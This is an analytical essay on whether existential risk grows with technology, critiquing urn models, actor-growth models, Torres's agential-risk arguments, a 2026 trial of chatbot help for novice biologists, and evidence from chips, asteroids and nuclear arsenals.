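When one ball in 100,000 is black, the chance of having drawn no black ball falls to one half after about 69,000 draws. At ten inventions a year, that takes around 6,930 years. If the pace starts at ten a year and doubles every decade, it takes 89 years. Both times match the worked example in the previous section because the hazard rate, which is b times the number of draws per year, starts at 0.01 percent here too.

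This version of the conjecture is simpler than the one based on the list. If invention grows exponentially, so does the hazard, even if inventions don't become any more dangerous. This assumes that b stays the same, the draws are independent and the supply of inventions never runs out.

Suppose that b starts at 1 percent but shrinks by 1 percent of its value with every draw, so that it is 0.99 percent for the second ball and 0.98 percent for the third. The chances then add up to 1, and the survival probability never falls below about 37 percent. If b stays at 1 percent, the chance of surviving a thousand draws is about 1 in 23,000. But there is no obvious reason for b to fall, and it could just as well rise as technology becomes more powerful.

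Drawing every ball from a finite urn is fatal if even one is black, and safe if none is. With one black ball among a thousand, the probability of survival falls in a straight line, to one half after 500 draws and zero after the last. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". This is true if people go on to empty a finite urn, but an endless urn could hold a single black ball that nobody ever draws.

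The draws probably aren't independent either, and Bostrom suggests several changes to the metaphor. The balls could have textures that hint at their colour, elastic bands could tie some of them together, and the urn could be a long tube, because some inventions have to come before others. He would also replace the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors grabbing for "gold and glory, and citations". Textures would let people avoid some black balls, if the crowd agreed to leave them alone. Elastic bands can raise the chance of survival. If 0.1 percent of the balls are black, the chance of surviving a thousand separate draws is 37 percent. If the balls come out in strings of ten that are all the same colour, a thousand balls amount to only a hundred separate draws, and the chance rises to 90 percent.

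In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that even with these repairs the urn metaphor treats invention as essentially random. He thinks experts could map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn, much as a good mechanic knows which of a car's tens of thousands of parts are likely to fail. He concedes that critics might call the space too complex to map, and replies that past declarations of impossibility have often been wrong. That is true, but mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, and nobody has that kind of experience with inventions that destroy civilisations.

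Even if the model is correct, the argument doesn't establish how large b is. Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. His hypothesis applies only if the world's capacity for policing and global governance stays as limited as it is now. It also covers damage well short of extinction: the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The share of balls that would kill everyone must be smaller than the share that would do this much damage, perhaps much smaller.

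#### What a clean record proves

Robert Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, tries to estimate the danger from the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball so far. He uses Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't happened in n trials, its estimated chance of happening on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), and its estimated chance of happening at least once in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

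It is hard to decide what counts as a draw. If each year since farming began counts, there have been 10,000 draws, and the risk for the next century is 1 percent. If only the years since 1750 count, the risk is 28 percent. Counting each year lived by each person since 1750 gives 62 percent, and counting each billion dollars of economic output gives 90 percent. The formula is essentially the future's share of all invention, past and future, so the estimate is high whenever the coming century is expected to produce a lot of invention compared with the past.

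Harling warns against taking the model too literally, and a reply by Nuño Sempere gives two reasons for caution. First, people can only apply Laplace's rule in worlds that have survived, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Second, the rule rules out an urn without any black balls. Suppose instead that there was initially an even chance that the urn had none. After 250 yearly draws since 1750 without a black ball, that chance rises to over 99 percent, and the estimated risk for the next century is about 0.1 percent instead of 28 percent. The record alone isn't enough to tell whether the danger is large or negligible, because the answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumptions.

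### Harmless inventions that pile up

Even an urn without a black ball might not be safe. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that white and grey balls can cause a collapse just by accumulating, because new technologies depend on older ones and on each other. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals may now need satellites, microchips and remote servers. Many farms need the same ones, so they can all fail together. In 2011, the tsunami in Japan closed a factory, and carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying pigment from it.

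If a system needs all its components to work, its chance of failure follows the same formula as the combined risk from separate dangers. A system with 100 components that each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a year has a 9.5 percent chance of failing that year. Giving every component an independent backup would reduce this to 0.01 percent, so complexity alone doesn't make a system fragile. But Manheim points out that engineers often use nearly identical backups, and a flaw that disables one copy of a program will usually disable the other. Companies also have little reason to pay for resilience that mostly protects everyone else. When they do pay for some, failures become rarer, so systems have longer to grow complicated before the next one.

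His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, a collapse eventually becomes nearly certain. He lists what would refute it: technologies that favour robustness over efficiency in every critical field, resources so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or a way of spotting weak points before they fail. He also admits that computer networks as a whole are robust, because engineers designed them to be. The mechanism is plausible and the supply-chain cases are real, but those cases are far less severe than extinction. A collapse that left scattered survivors would count as an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered.

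#### Inventions that cancel each other

Some inventions make others less dangerous. For example, a cheap and fast way of producing vaccines reduces the danger from engineered viruses that haven't been created yet. Bostrom allows for this, describing vulnerabilities that begin with one invention and end when protection becomes affordable, although he suspects that some, perhaps including those created by nuclear weapons, might never end.

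The danger then depends on the order of the draws. Suppose that one ball is black and k others would each neutralise it completely if drawn first. In a random order, the black ball comes before all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one half if there is one antidote and one in six if there are five. More inventions can therefore mean less danger. But the order may well not be random, since Bostrom thinks a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a global defence against it. Until its remedy arrives, each danger adds to a backlog of unmanaged ones.

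### Dangers nobody has thought of

Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the following hundred years. They would have missed most of the ones in his book, because physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and genetic engineering and computers came later. Dickens sees a trend in Ord's estimates, which rate natural risks as the least likely to destroy humanity, existing human-made risks as more likely, and risks that future technology may create as the most likely. He suggests that the next risks to be discovered might be worse still. In a footnote, he adds that technology appears to be growing hyperbolically, toward a mathematical singularity, and that if risk grew in proportion, the chance of catastrophe could quickly approach 100 percent. Dickens is no more than 50 percent confident that his main argument is correct.

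Dickens distinguishes between dangers that already exist unnoticed and dangers that will only become possible later. Unnoticed dangers make the present riskier than it looks, but only the later ones support the conjecture that risk is rising, and people can say very little about them. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made causes over the next century at 1 in 30, while Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from unknown consequences at 1 in 1,000.

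The pattern in Ord's estimates may also arise because a new danger has a shorter track record, so cautious people will rate it higher than an old one even if the two are equally dangerous. Dickens considers this explanation and doesn't find it compelling. Humanity has lived with asteroids for about 200,000 years. If they had a constant chance of destroying it above 0.0015 percent a year, the odds of lasting this long would have been under 5 percent. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the same test rules out only a yearly risk above 3.6 percent.

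Torres (2016) argues in *A New Doomsday Argument* that even humanity's long record of survival is no comfort, because nobody would be around to observe a world in which the disaster had already happened. That is right about the survival record, but there is other evidence. Smaller asteroids leave craters without killing everyone, and scientists can use those craters to estimate how often larger asteroids arrive.

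The more radical part of the argument is about things people can't know. In the 1890s, horses were filling cities with manure, and many people welcomed the car as an environmental saviour because climate science wasn't yet advanced enough to predict the effects of its exhaust. Torres calls a danger like this *knowledge-relative*, meaning that people can't foresee it at the time but later science can explain it. A *mind-relative* danger is one that no human could ever grasp, just as a dog can't understand an internal combustion engine. Writing as Verdoux in 2010, Torres had already used the term "risk mysterianism" for the idea that human minds may be unable to assess some risks, because of either the type of problem or its size and complexity. Torres's remedy, as in the December 2009 article, was to enhance human minds.

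Torres concludes that people should raise their estimates of annihilation, "whatever they happen to be". This can't be right as a general rule, because anyone who followed it would have to keep raising their estimate until it reached 100 percent. A single allowance for unknown dangers, such as Ord's 1 in 30, is reasonable. People may also be unable to understand some of the things that keep them safe.

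Torres makes a stronger case that knowledge-relative dangers are a reason to speed up science. The 2016 article gives an example in which a fatal experiment is due in six years and the theory that would expose the danger is due in ten. Getting the theory within five years would save everyone. But if all of science moved twice as fast, the experiment would happen in three years and the theory would still come too late, in five. Only speeding up the theory relative to the experiment would help.

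None of this shows that unknown dangers are becoming more numerous. A natural hazard beyond human understanding has presumably always existed and adds the same risk every year. Unknown dangers from new technology could increase with the number of inventions, or decrease if science uncovers them faster than engineers create them.

The history of discoveries is some evidence of a trend, but it also reflects how hard people were looking. In 2002 Bostrom found it surprising how little systematic work anyone had done on existential risk. When people start searching a neglected field, they find a lot at first, just as a new birdwatcher's list grows quickly even though no new species are evolving. This early growth in the list of dangers may already be over. All nine named categories in Ord's 2020 book appear in Bostrom's paper, either on his list or among the hazards he considered and left out.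 But as Stefan Schubert remarks in a reply to Dickens, some of these categories are broad enough to contain dangers that nobody has imagined yet.

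## Does the number of people able to cause a catastrophe keep growing?

The yearly risk would rise if more people gained the means to set off existing dangers, even if nobody invented a new kind. Joy worried about this in 2000. Shovelain and Turchin tried to quantify it in a November 2018 draft about technologies that get cheaper as they improve. Their main examples are engineered viruses and artificial intelligence that doesn't share human aims.

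An *actor* here is any person, group or state able to cause a global catastrophe, whether or not they want to. The draft assumes that every actor, whatever their motives, has the same small chance of causing one each year, on purpose or by mistake.

### A fixed number of actors

The simplest version of the model comes from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017). Sotos wanted to estimate how long technological civilisations last, which is one of the factors in Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations that might be sending signals. Few people have ever been able to end civilisation on Earth, but Sotos thinks biotechnology could give that power to thousands or millions. He uses PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the skills. The catastrophe he models is the end of technical civilisation, which some people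 might survive.

If there are n actors, and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The formula for separate dangers also works for separate actors. In an example from Shovelain and Turchin, each of 100 actors has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total yearly risk is about 0.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent after about a century and 95 percent after about 3,000 years.

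Sotos's basic formula uses a fixed number of actors. One objection is that this number would change, because technological civilisations tend either to develop quickly or to run out of resources. This is a fair criticism of the basic formula, but an appendix to Sotos's paper allows for a growing number of actors.

### A number that doubles every two years

Shovelain and Turchin assume that as equipment gets cheaper, the number of actors grows exponentially:

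n(t) = ae^(kt)

Their example starts with one actor, keeps p at 1 in 100,000, and is meant to have the number of actors double every two years, as in Moore's law. They conclude that the chance of catastrophe goes from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s. In their table, the chance rises from 1.4 percent in 2020 to 98.7 percent in 2030, though they label the years as illustrative.

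The correct calculation multiplies together the chances of surviving each year, given the number of actors in that year. The draft contains this formula, but its graph and table instead put the final number of actors into the formula for a constant number of actors. In a comment left in the text, someone writes, "I still don't understand from where the 'product' sign appears here", and asks why one formula can't simply be substituted into the other.

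The shortcut overstates the risk because it treats everyone who has access at the end as if they had had it from the beginning. At the draft's growth rate, there are about 22,000 actors by year 20. The shortcut counts 20 years of risk for each of them, or 440,000 actor-years. But most of them gained access only in the last few years, so the true total is about 44,000. The chance of catastrophe by year 20 is therefore 36 percent, while the shortcut gives 99 percent.

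The growth rate is wrong too. The draft uses k = 0.5 per year, which means doubling every 1.4 years, but doubling every two years requires a k of about 0.35.

| Chance of catastrophe | Year reached with the shortcut | Year reached with the correct sum | Year reached with the correct sum and a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 50% | 17 | 21 | 29 |
| 99% | 20 | 25 | 35 |

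These corrections change the dates, but the rise is still steep. With a doubling time of two years, the climb from 1 to 99 percent still takes about nine doublings, or 18 years. "Dangerous decade" is still a reasonable name for the middle of the climb, since going from 10 to 90 percent takes about nine years.

The table in the draft treats 2020 as year 10, so the model starts with a single actor in 2010. With that start date, the shortcut gives a 37 percent chance of catastrophe by 2026. The corrected figure is 0.7 percent, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is hardly evidence against the corrected model. The corrected model reaches a 50 percent chance in 2039. Shovelain and Turchin chose the starting number of actors and the risk per actor for illustration rather than estimating them, so that date isn't a forecast.

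The table also lists a 95 percent chance of catastrophe after 100 doublings with a fixed number of actors, but its formula gives 9.5 percent. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, and it makes that scenario seem far more dangerous than it is.

One of their refinements could partly justify the faster growth rate. Wealth in the United States roughly follows a power law, and by their figures, halving the price of something lets about three times as many people afford it. If prices halved every two years, the number of actors would double about every 15 months. But the threefold estimate is based on a study of the very rich, so it applies better to equipment that only millionaires can buy than to a kit costing a few hundred dollars.

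### Tools that become more dangerous

In the next version of the model, p grows as well, because the technology becomes more capable of causing a catastrophe:

p(t) = be^(ce^(dt))

Here the exponent itself grows exponentially. Shovelain and Turchin justify this by assuming that the number of researchers grows exponentially and that each makes steady progress. In their example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 2 percent to almost 100 percent in less than a year. About six weeks later, each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, p, passes 100 percent, which is impossible. The draft includes a bracketed question about whether the formula should cap p at 1.

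Correcting the shortcut would delay the jump by only a few months. The jump is sudden almost entirely because of the formula and constants chosen, and the draft gives no evidence for either. If p only doubled every two years, as the number of actors does, the hazard would double every year, and the climb from 1 to 99 percent would take about nine years instead of 18. Shovelain and Turchin also concede that most actors would avoid using something almost sure to kill them, so p might stop rising for anyone who wants to live and understands the danger.

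Shovelain and Turchin also wanted to include a growing number of kinds of danger, but they never finished and left four question marks where the equation should be. In a note on the version they later posted online, one of them says that work stopped in 2018 and that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in accumulated risk still holds. That claim is too strong if only the number of actors is growing. The chance of catastrophe then grows exponentially while it is small, and faster growth requires the extra assumption about p.

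### When actors differ, or run out

In the model, a newcomer with a home laboratory is as likely as a government to cause a catastrophe in any given year. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, drop this assumption for biological attacks. In their model, an attack requires a series of steps, and an actor's chance of completing each one depends on its power, roughly its resources and skill. A few actors are very powerful and many are weak. They find that an attack would probably come from one of the powerful few, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

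Suppose, for illustration, that ten powerful actors each have a 90 percent chance of completing any step of a task, and a million weak actors each have a 10 percent chance. If they all attempted a task with ten steps, three or four of the powerful actors would succeed on average, and almost certainly none of the weak ones. With only three steps, about seven powerful actors and a thousand weak ones would succeed. Weak actors would account for most of the successes once the task had five steps or fewer. A technology could therefore spread for years without adding much danger, then become far more dangerous when somebody automates a few of the steps.

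Nelson has since made a related complaint with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They wrote that the focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", as quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

If new actors are less dangerous than earlier ones, the hazard grows more slowly than the number of actors. Suppose the second actor is half as dangerous as the first, the third a third as dangerous, and so on. A million actors together are then only about 14 times as dangerous as the first alone, and exponential growth in their number would raise the hazard by a roughly constant amount each year. New actors could also be more dangerous than earlier ones, if they are more careless or face fewer checks.

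The number of actors also has to stop growing once everyone has access. Shovelain and Turchin mention that enrolment in machine learning courses had been growing about tenfold a year since 2015. Ten years at that rate would multiply the number of students by ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

If all eight billion people were able to cause a catastrophe, and each had a one in a trillion chance per year of doing so, the risk would level off at 0.8 percent a year. If the number of people with this ability started at one and doubled every two years, it would reach eight billion after 66 years, with a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe by then. The cumulative chance would reach 50 percent after about 150 years and 99 percent after about 640. Catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but the risk would not be concentrated in a single decade. At this growth rate, the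 cumulative chance reaches 99 percent before everyone has the ability only if the yearly risk per person is above about 1 in 5 billion. Nobody knows whether the real figure is above or below this very low threshold.

The formulas also treat the actors as independent, so nothing one of them does changes the odds for the rest. Real actors watch and copy each other, and an accident in one laboratory can lead to stricter rules in every laboratory. Their chances of causing a catastrophe also depend on the same facts about what is possible. If there is a 50 percent chance that no engineered virus could ever kill everyone, the chance of extinction from engineered viruses can't exceed 50 percent, even if billions of people can make them.

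### Who would want it

Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that people who study existential risk had focused on dangerous tools and neglected the actors who might use them. A world with many species-killing technologies and a peaceful population could be safer than a world with one such technology and a warlike population.

Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. To cause extinction on purpose, an actor would have to be omnicidal, meaning that they want everyone else to die, and suicidal or at least indifferent to their own survival. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it.

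Torres lists five types of actor that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe:

- superintelligent machines, which Torres counts as actors and not as tools
- individuals or groups with private grievances
- radical environmentalists
- religious terrorists
- rogue states, which are more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to kill everyone

The second type may have the most potential members. Among religious groups, Torres finds no notable one that sought both its own death and everyone else's. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 12 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected a world war that its own members could survive. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed only themselves.

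The test is too strict in requiring attackers to be suicidal. Someone who hoped to outlive everyone else in a bunker, or who believed that God would spare the faithful, wouldn't be suicidal but could still end the species. Even a very rare motive could matter if everyone had the means to act on it. If one person in a hundred million would carry out such an attack, a population of eight billion would include 80 of them.

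*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. This is compatible with Torres's argument, because a group might want to kill millions without wanting to kill everyone. The historical record doesn't show how common the motive is, because attacks would be rare whether few people wanted to carry them out or many wanted to but couldn't.

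### Accidents

Torres thinks far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. If even a small percentage of the 9.3 billion people projected for 2050 had home biology laboratories, the chance of somebody releasing a pathogen could be unacceptably high. Professionals make mistakes too. A laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu.

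But accidents aren't necessarily the greater risk just because many people could cause one. If 93 million people, 1 percent of a population of 9.3 billion, each had a one in ten billion chance per year of accidentally ending humanity, the yearly risk would be about 0.9 percent. A single person trying to kill everyone, with a 1 percent chance of success each year, would add slightly more risk than all of them together.

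An accident could cause extinction only if someone was already working with something capable of killing everyone. Ordinary laboratory leaks don't involve anything that deadly, and Shovelain and Turchin accept that the most likely biological catastrophes are smaller. They think the most dangerous behaviour is "rational risk-taking", in which someone acts for an advantage and underestimates the harm. Torres gives the example of a state that uses nuclear weapons to gain power and misjudges how many it can launch without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

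### Is access really spreading?

Shovelain and Turchin argue that access to dangerous technology is spreading. They cite the falling price of reading DNA, do-it-yourself kits for genetic modification and the history of computer viruses. The number of viruses grew a thousandfold in the 1980s, and by the 2010s about a million new pieces of malware appeared each day. Computers are still usable, however, which partly weakens their argument. Cheap equipment also helps only people who know how to use it.

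People have long predicted that amateur biology would become widespread. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2003 article saying that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and a 2008 article that imagined almost anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. The paper calls it a "myth" that synthetic biology had created a community of amateurs who could offer bioterrorists knowledge, tools and equipment.

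Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental evidence on whether artificial intelligence is changing the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

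In the chatbot group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference of one person that is not statistically significant. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, and tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of participants to finish without chatbots and 40 percent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those chatbots therefore probably didn't have a large effect, but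 they may have had a modest one.

In Shovelain and Turchin's model, if the number of actors doubles every two years, it grows 1.4-fold each year. Even if the estimate from the trial carried over directly to the number of actors, it would amount to about one year's growth. The conjecture requires that growth to repeat year after year, and a single trial can't show whether it will.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Someone who finished the tasks would still be far from able to end humanity. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined group could take years or recruit an expert.

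Newer chatbots may help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing, was not the only obstacle. The paper also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but only another laboratory trial could show how much that helps a beginner.

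Some biosecurity researchers think people rely too much on the need for tacit knowledge to prevent attacks. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. That is a good reason to worry about attacks, but the simplest forms of misuse probably couldn't kill everyone.

Automation could eventually remove some of the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai in which AI programs turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with some of the breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with such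 a system. It is still an example, in Sandberg and Nelson's terms, of machines taking over some of the steps.

Access to dangerous technology doesn't always widen. Nine states have nuclear weapons 81 years after the first test, so the number has doubled about every 26 years on average. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Governments can restrict biological materials too. In 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise".

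## Evidence that danger rises with technology

The conjecture in *An Existential Risk Singularity?* depends on technology growing exponentially and on danger keeping pace with it. These two claims need separate evidence.

### How fast technology grows

Technology as a whole has no unit of measurement, so the evidence comes from things people can count, above all transistors. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, from 2024, has 208 billion, partly because it joins two chips. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years.

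This growth has become much harder to achieve. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. By the end of that period, chipmakers needed eighteen times as much research to keep the same pace, which meant doubling their research effort about every ten years.

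Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He finds that discoveries have similarly become harder to make in medicine and farming. Each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields was 15 percent lower.

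The history of chips shows that exponential growth can continue while research productivity falls, but only if research effort keeps increasing. If productivity fell by the same proportion with each doubling of the transistor count, and research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the count would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. It would have grown roughly as the fifth power of time rather than exponentially.

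Thorstad considers ever-rising research effort unsustainable. In 2022 he reported that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade and that most of the others thought it already had. Nvidia's Blackwell chip suggests that the second group was premature, at least about the number of transistors in a processor. Thorstad also doubts that artificial researchers would solve the problem, because new ideas would become harder to find no matter who was looking. This is a good argument against endless growth but a weaker one against another few decades of growth, since artificial researchers would add to the total research effort, and rising effort kept Moore's law going.

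Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that machine intelligence will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The existential risk singularity doesn't require anything so extreme, but it does require fast growth to continue. Exponential growth can be slow. He calculates that something growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, whereas something that doubles every two years takes twenty. Computing has improved unusually fast, so it is a poor guide to how quickly other technologies will improve.

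Many quantities grow quickly and then level off in an S-shaped curve. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and demographers increasingly expect it to peak this century.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If a technology is at 1 percent of its ceiling and doubling every two years, it will reach about 10 percent in seven years. That is only about a tenth less than a true exponential would reach, a gap that could easily go unnoticed in rough data. The 2009 post refers readers to the forecaster Theodore Modis in support of Kurzweil's chart, but Thorstad cites Modis for the warning that accelerating growth may flatten out.

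Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one slows, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This pattern has held well in computing, but it depends on a replacement arriving in time, and past replacements don't guarantee the next. The evidence supports long stretches of exponential growth in some technologies, but not a single exponential law for technology as a whole.

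### How danger depends on capability

If a dangerous capability doubles every two years, the danger could stay flat, jump, double at the same pace or level off.

Mirror bacteria are an example of a threshold. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the group thinks such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one yet. Biologists could improve their methods many times without creating any danger from mirror bacteria, and then create a great deal of it with one successful experiment.

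The danger from laboratory accidents is closer to proportional to the number of laboratories doing risky work. If twice as many laboratories run the same risky experiment with the same precautions, the chance of an escape roughly doubles. The chance that the escape causes a pandemic then depends on how often workers get infected and how often containment fails. But proportionality does not establish how large the risk is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a dispute over experiments on flu viruses in which two sets of researchers used the same simple model and got probabilities more than ten million times apart.

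The danger from nuclear weapons can level off as arsenals grow. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The American and Russian arsenals are about thirty times as large as the Indian and Pakistani ones, but the estimated death toll is only about two and a half times as high. Most of the deaths would come from famine in a nuclear winter, and the number of cities that can burn and people who can starve is limited. Reisner and colleagues expect much less smoke and less severe effects.

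A formula covers many of the cases in between. If danger is proportional to capability raised to the power b, and capability doubles every D years, danger doubles every D/b years. If capability doubles every two years, for example, danger doubles every two years when b is 1, every four when b is one half, and every twenty when b is one tenth. Nobody has measured b for extinction risk.

### When danger fell as technology advanced

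The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2023 count of about 12,512, of which the United States held 5,244 and Russia 5,889. The total fell by about 82 percent while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a hundred-thousandfold. Governments decided to have fewer warheads even though the knowledge of how to build them remained.

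The danger probably fell by less than 82 percent. The death toll levels off as arsenals grow, so cuts to large arsenals reduce it only slowly. The remaining warheads are enough for a war that Xia and colleagues expect would kill over 5 billion people. The chance of war depends on politics as well as the number of warheads, and ÓhÉigeartaigh points to rising tensions and the failure to renew arms treaties. The decline in warheads still shows that the amount of a dangerous technology can fall while technology in general advances.

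By contrast, better technology has lowered the estimated danger from asteroids. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that bodies at least a kilometre wide hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers had then catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous objects. They have now tracked about 95 percent of the asteroids over a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the chance of such an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. The estimate is 24 times lower because astronomers now know that most of these asteroids aren't heading for Earth. Bostrom defines risk relative to what people know, so by his definition the risk itself has fallen.

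### What the 2009 probabilities measure

Torres also offered three probabilities as evidence of a trend: the very low chance of an asteroid impact, President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and estimates by Bostrom and Rees for the coming century. Torres conceded that they were "not entirely commensurate", but this understates the problem, because the probabilities cover different events over different periods.

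According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Bostrom's paper repeats the estimate as one Kennedy "is said" to have made. The Harvard Gazette (2007) instead credits the same odds to historians looking back, and gives an estimated 100 million deaths, about 3 percent of the people alive in 1962. Such a war would have been terrible but nowhere near extinction. Kennedy may have been too optimistic, because former Soviet officials revealed at reunions after the Cold War that Cuba had held nine tactical nuclear missiles, which the local commander could have fired without further orders.

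The odds also cover a crisis that lasted about two weeks. Converting them into a yearly risk of extinction requires knowing how often such crises happen and how likely the resulting war is to kill everyone. If a crisis happened every fifty years, each crisis had a one in three chance of leading to war, and each war had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, the yearly risk would be about 0.007 percent. Torres skips these steps and treats Kennedy's odds as evidence about "annihilation".

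If Kennedy's odds really were odds of annihilation, they would count against the trend. A one in three chance within two weeks is a far higher rate of danger than an even chance within a century, so danger would have peaked in 1962 and then dropped more than a thousandfold. Torres partly concedes this in a caption saying that the Cold War may be an exception to the rising curve.

Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit, and his figure includes disasters that people would survive. Torres added "within the next century" to the estimate and described the outcome as the end of *Homo sapiens*. The time limit matters because, if the risk is constant, a 25 percent chance of disaster within a hundred years means a yearly risk of 0.29 percent, while the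 same chance within ten thousand years means a yearly risk of 0.0029 percent.

Rees's estimate does have a date attached, but it is about the collapse of civilisation, which humanity could survive. He gave "our present civilisation on earth" no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Tickell quotes this sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of Rees's book, and professes greater faith in human ingenuity. When the interviewer in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* asked Rees whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. Torres and Beard and colleagues all misread the figure as an estimate of human extinction.

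Bostrom's paper also includes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. The remark doesn't fit well with his 1955 essay, and it is a reminder that brilliant people can be certain about the future and wrong.

### Later estimates

More recent estimates at least tend to be clear about what they cover. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, a figure he intends to convey only "the right order of magnitude". ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard such figures as partly guesswork, and notes that Thorstad has criticised Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

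Surveys combine many people's guesses. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed experts on global catastrophic risk and got a combined estimate of a 19 percent chance of human extinction before 2100. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Beard and colleagues point out that people often fill in such surveys at conferences, where they are likely to influence each other.

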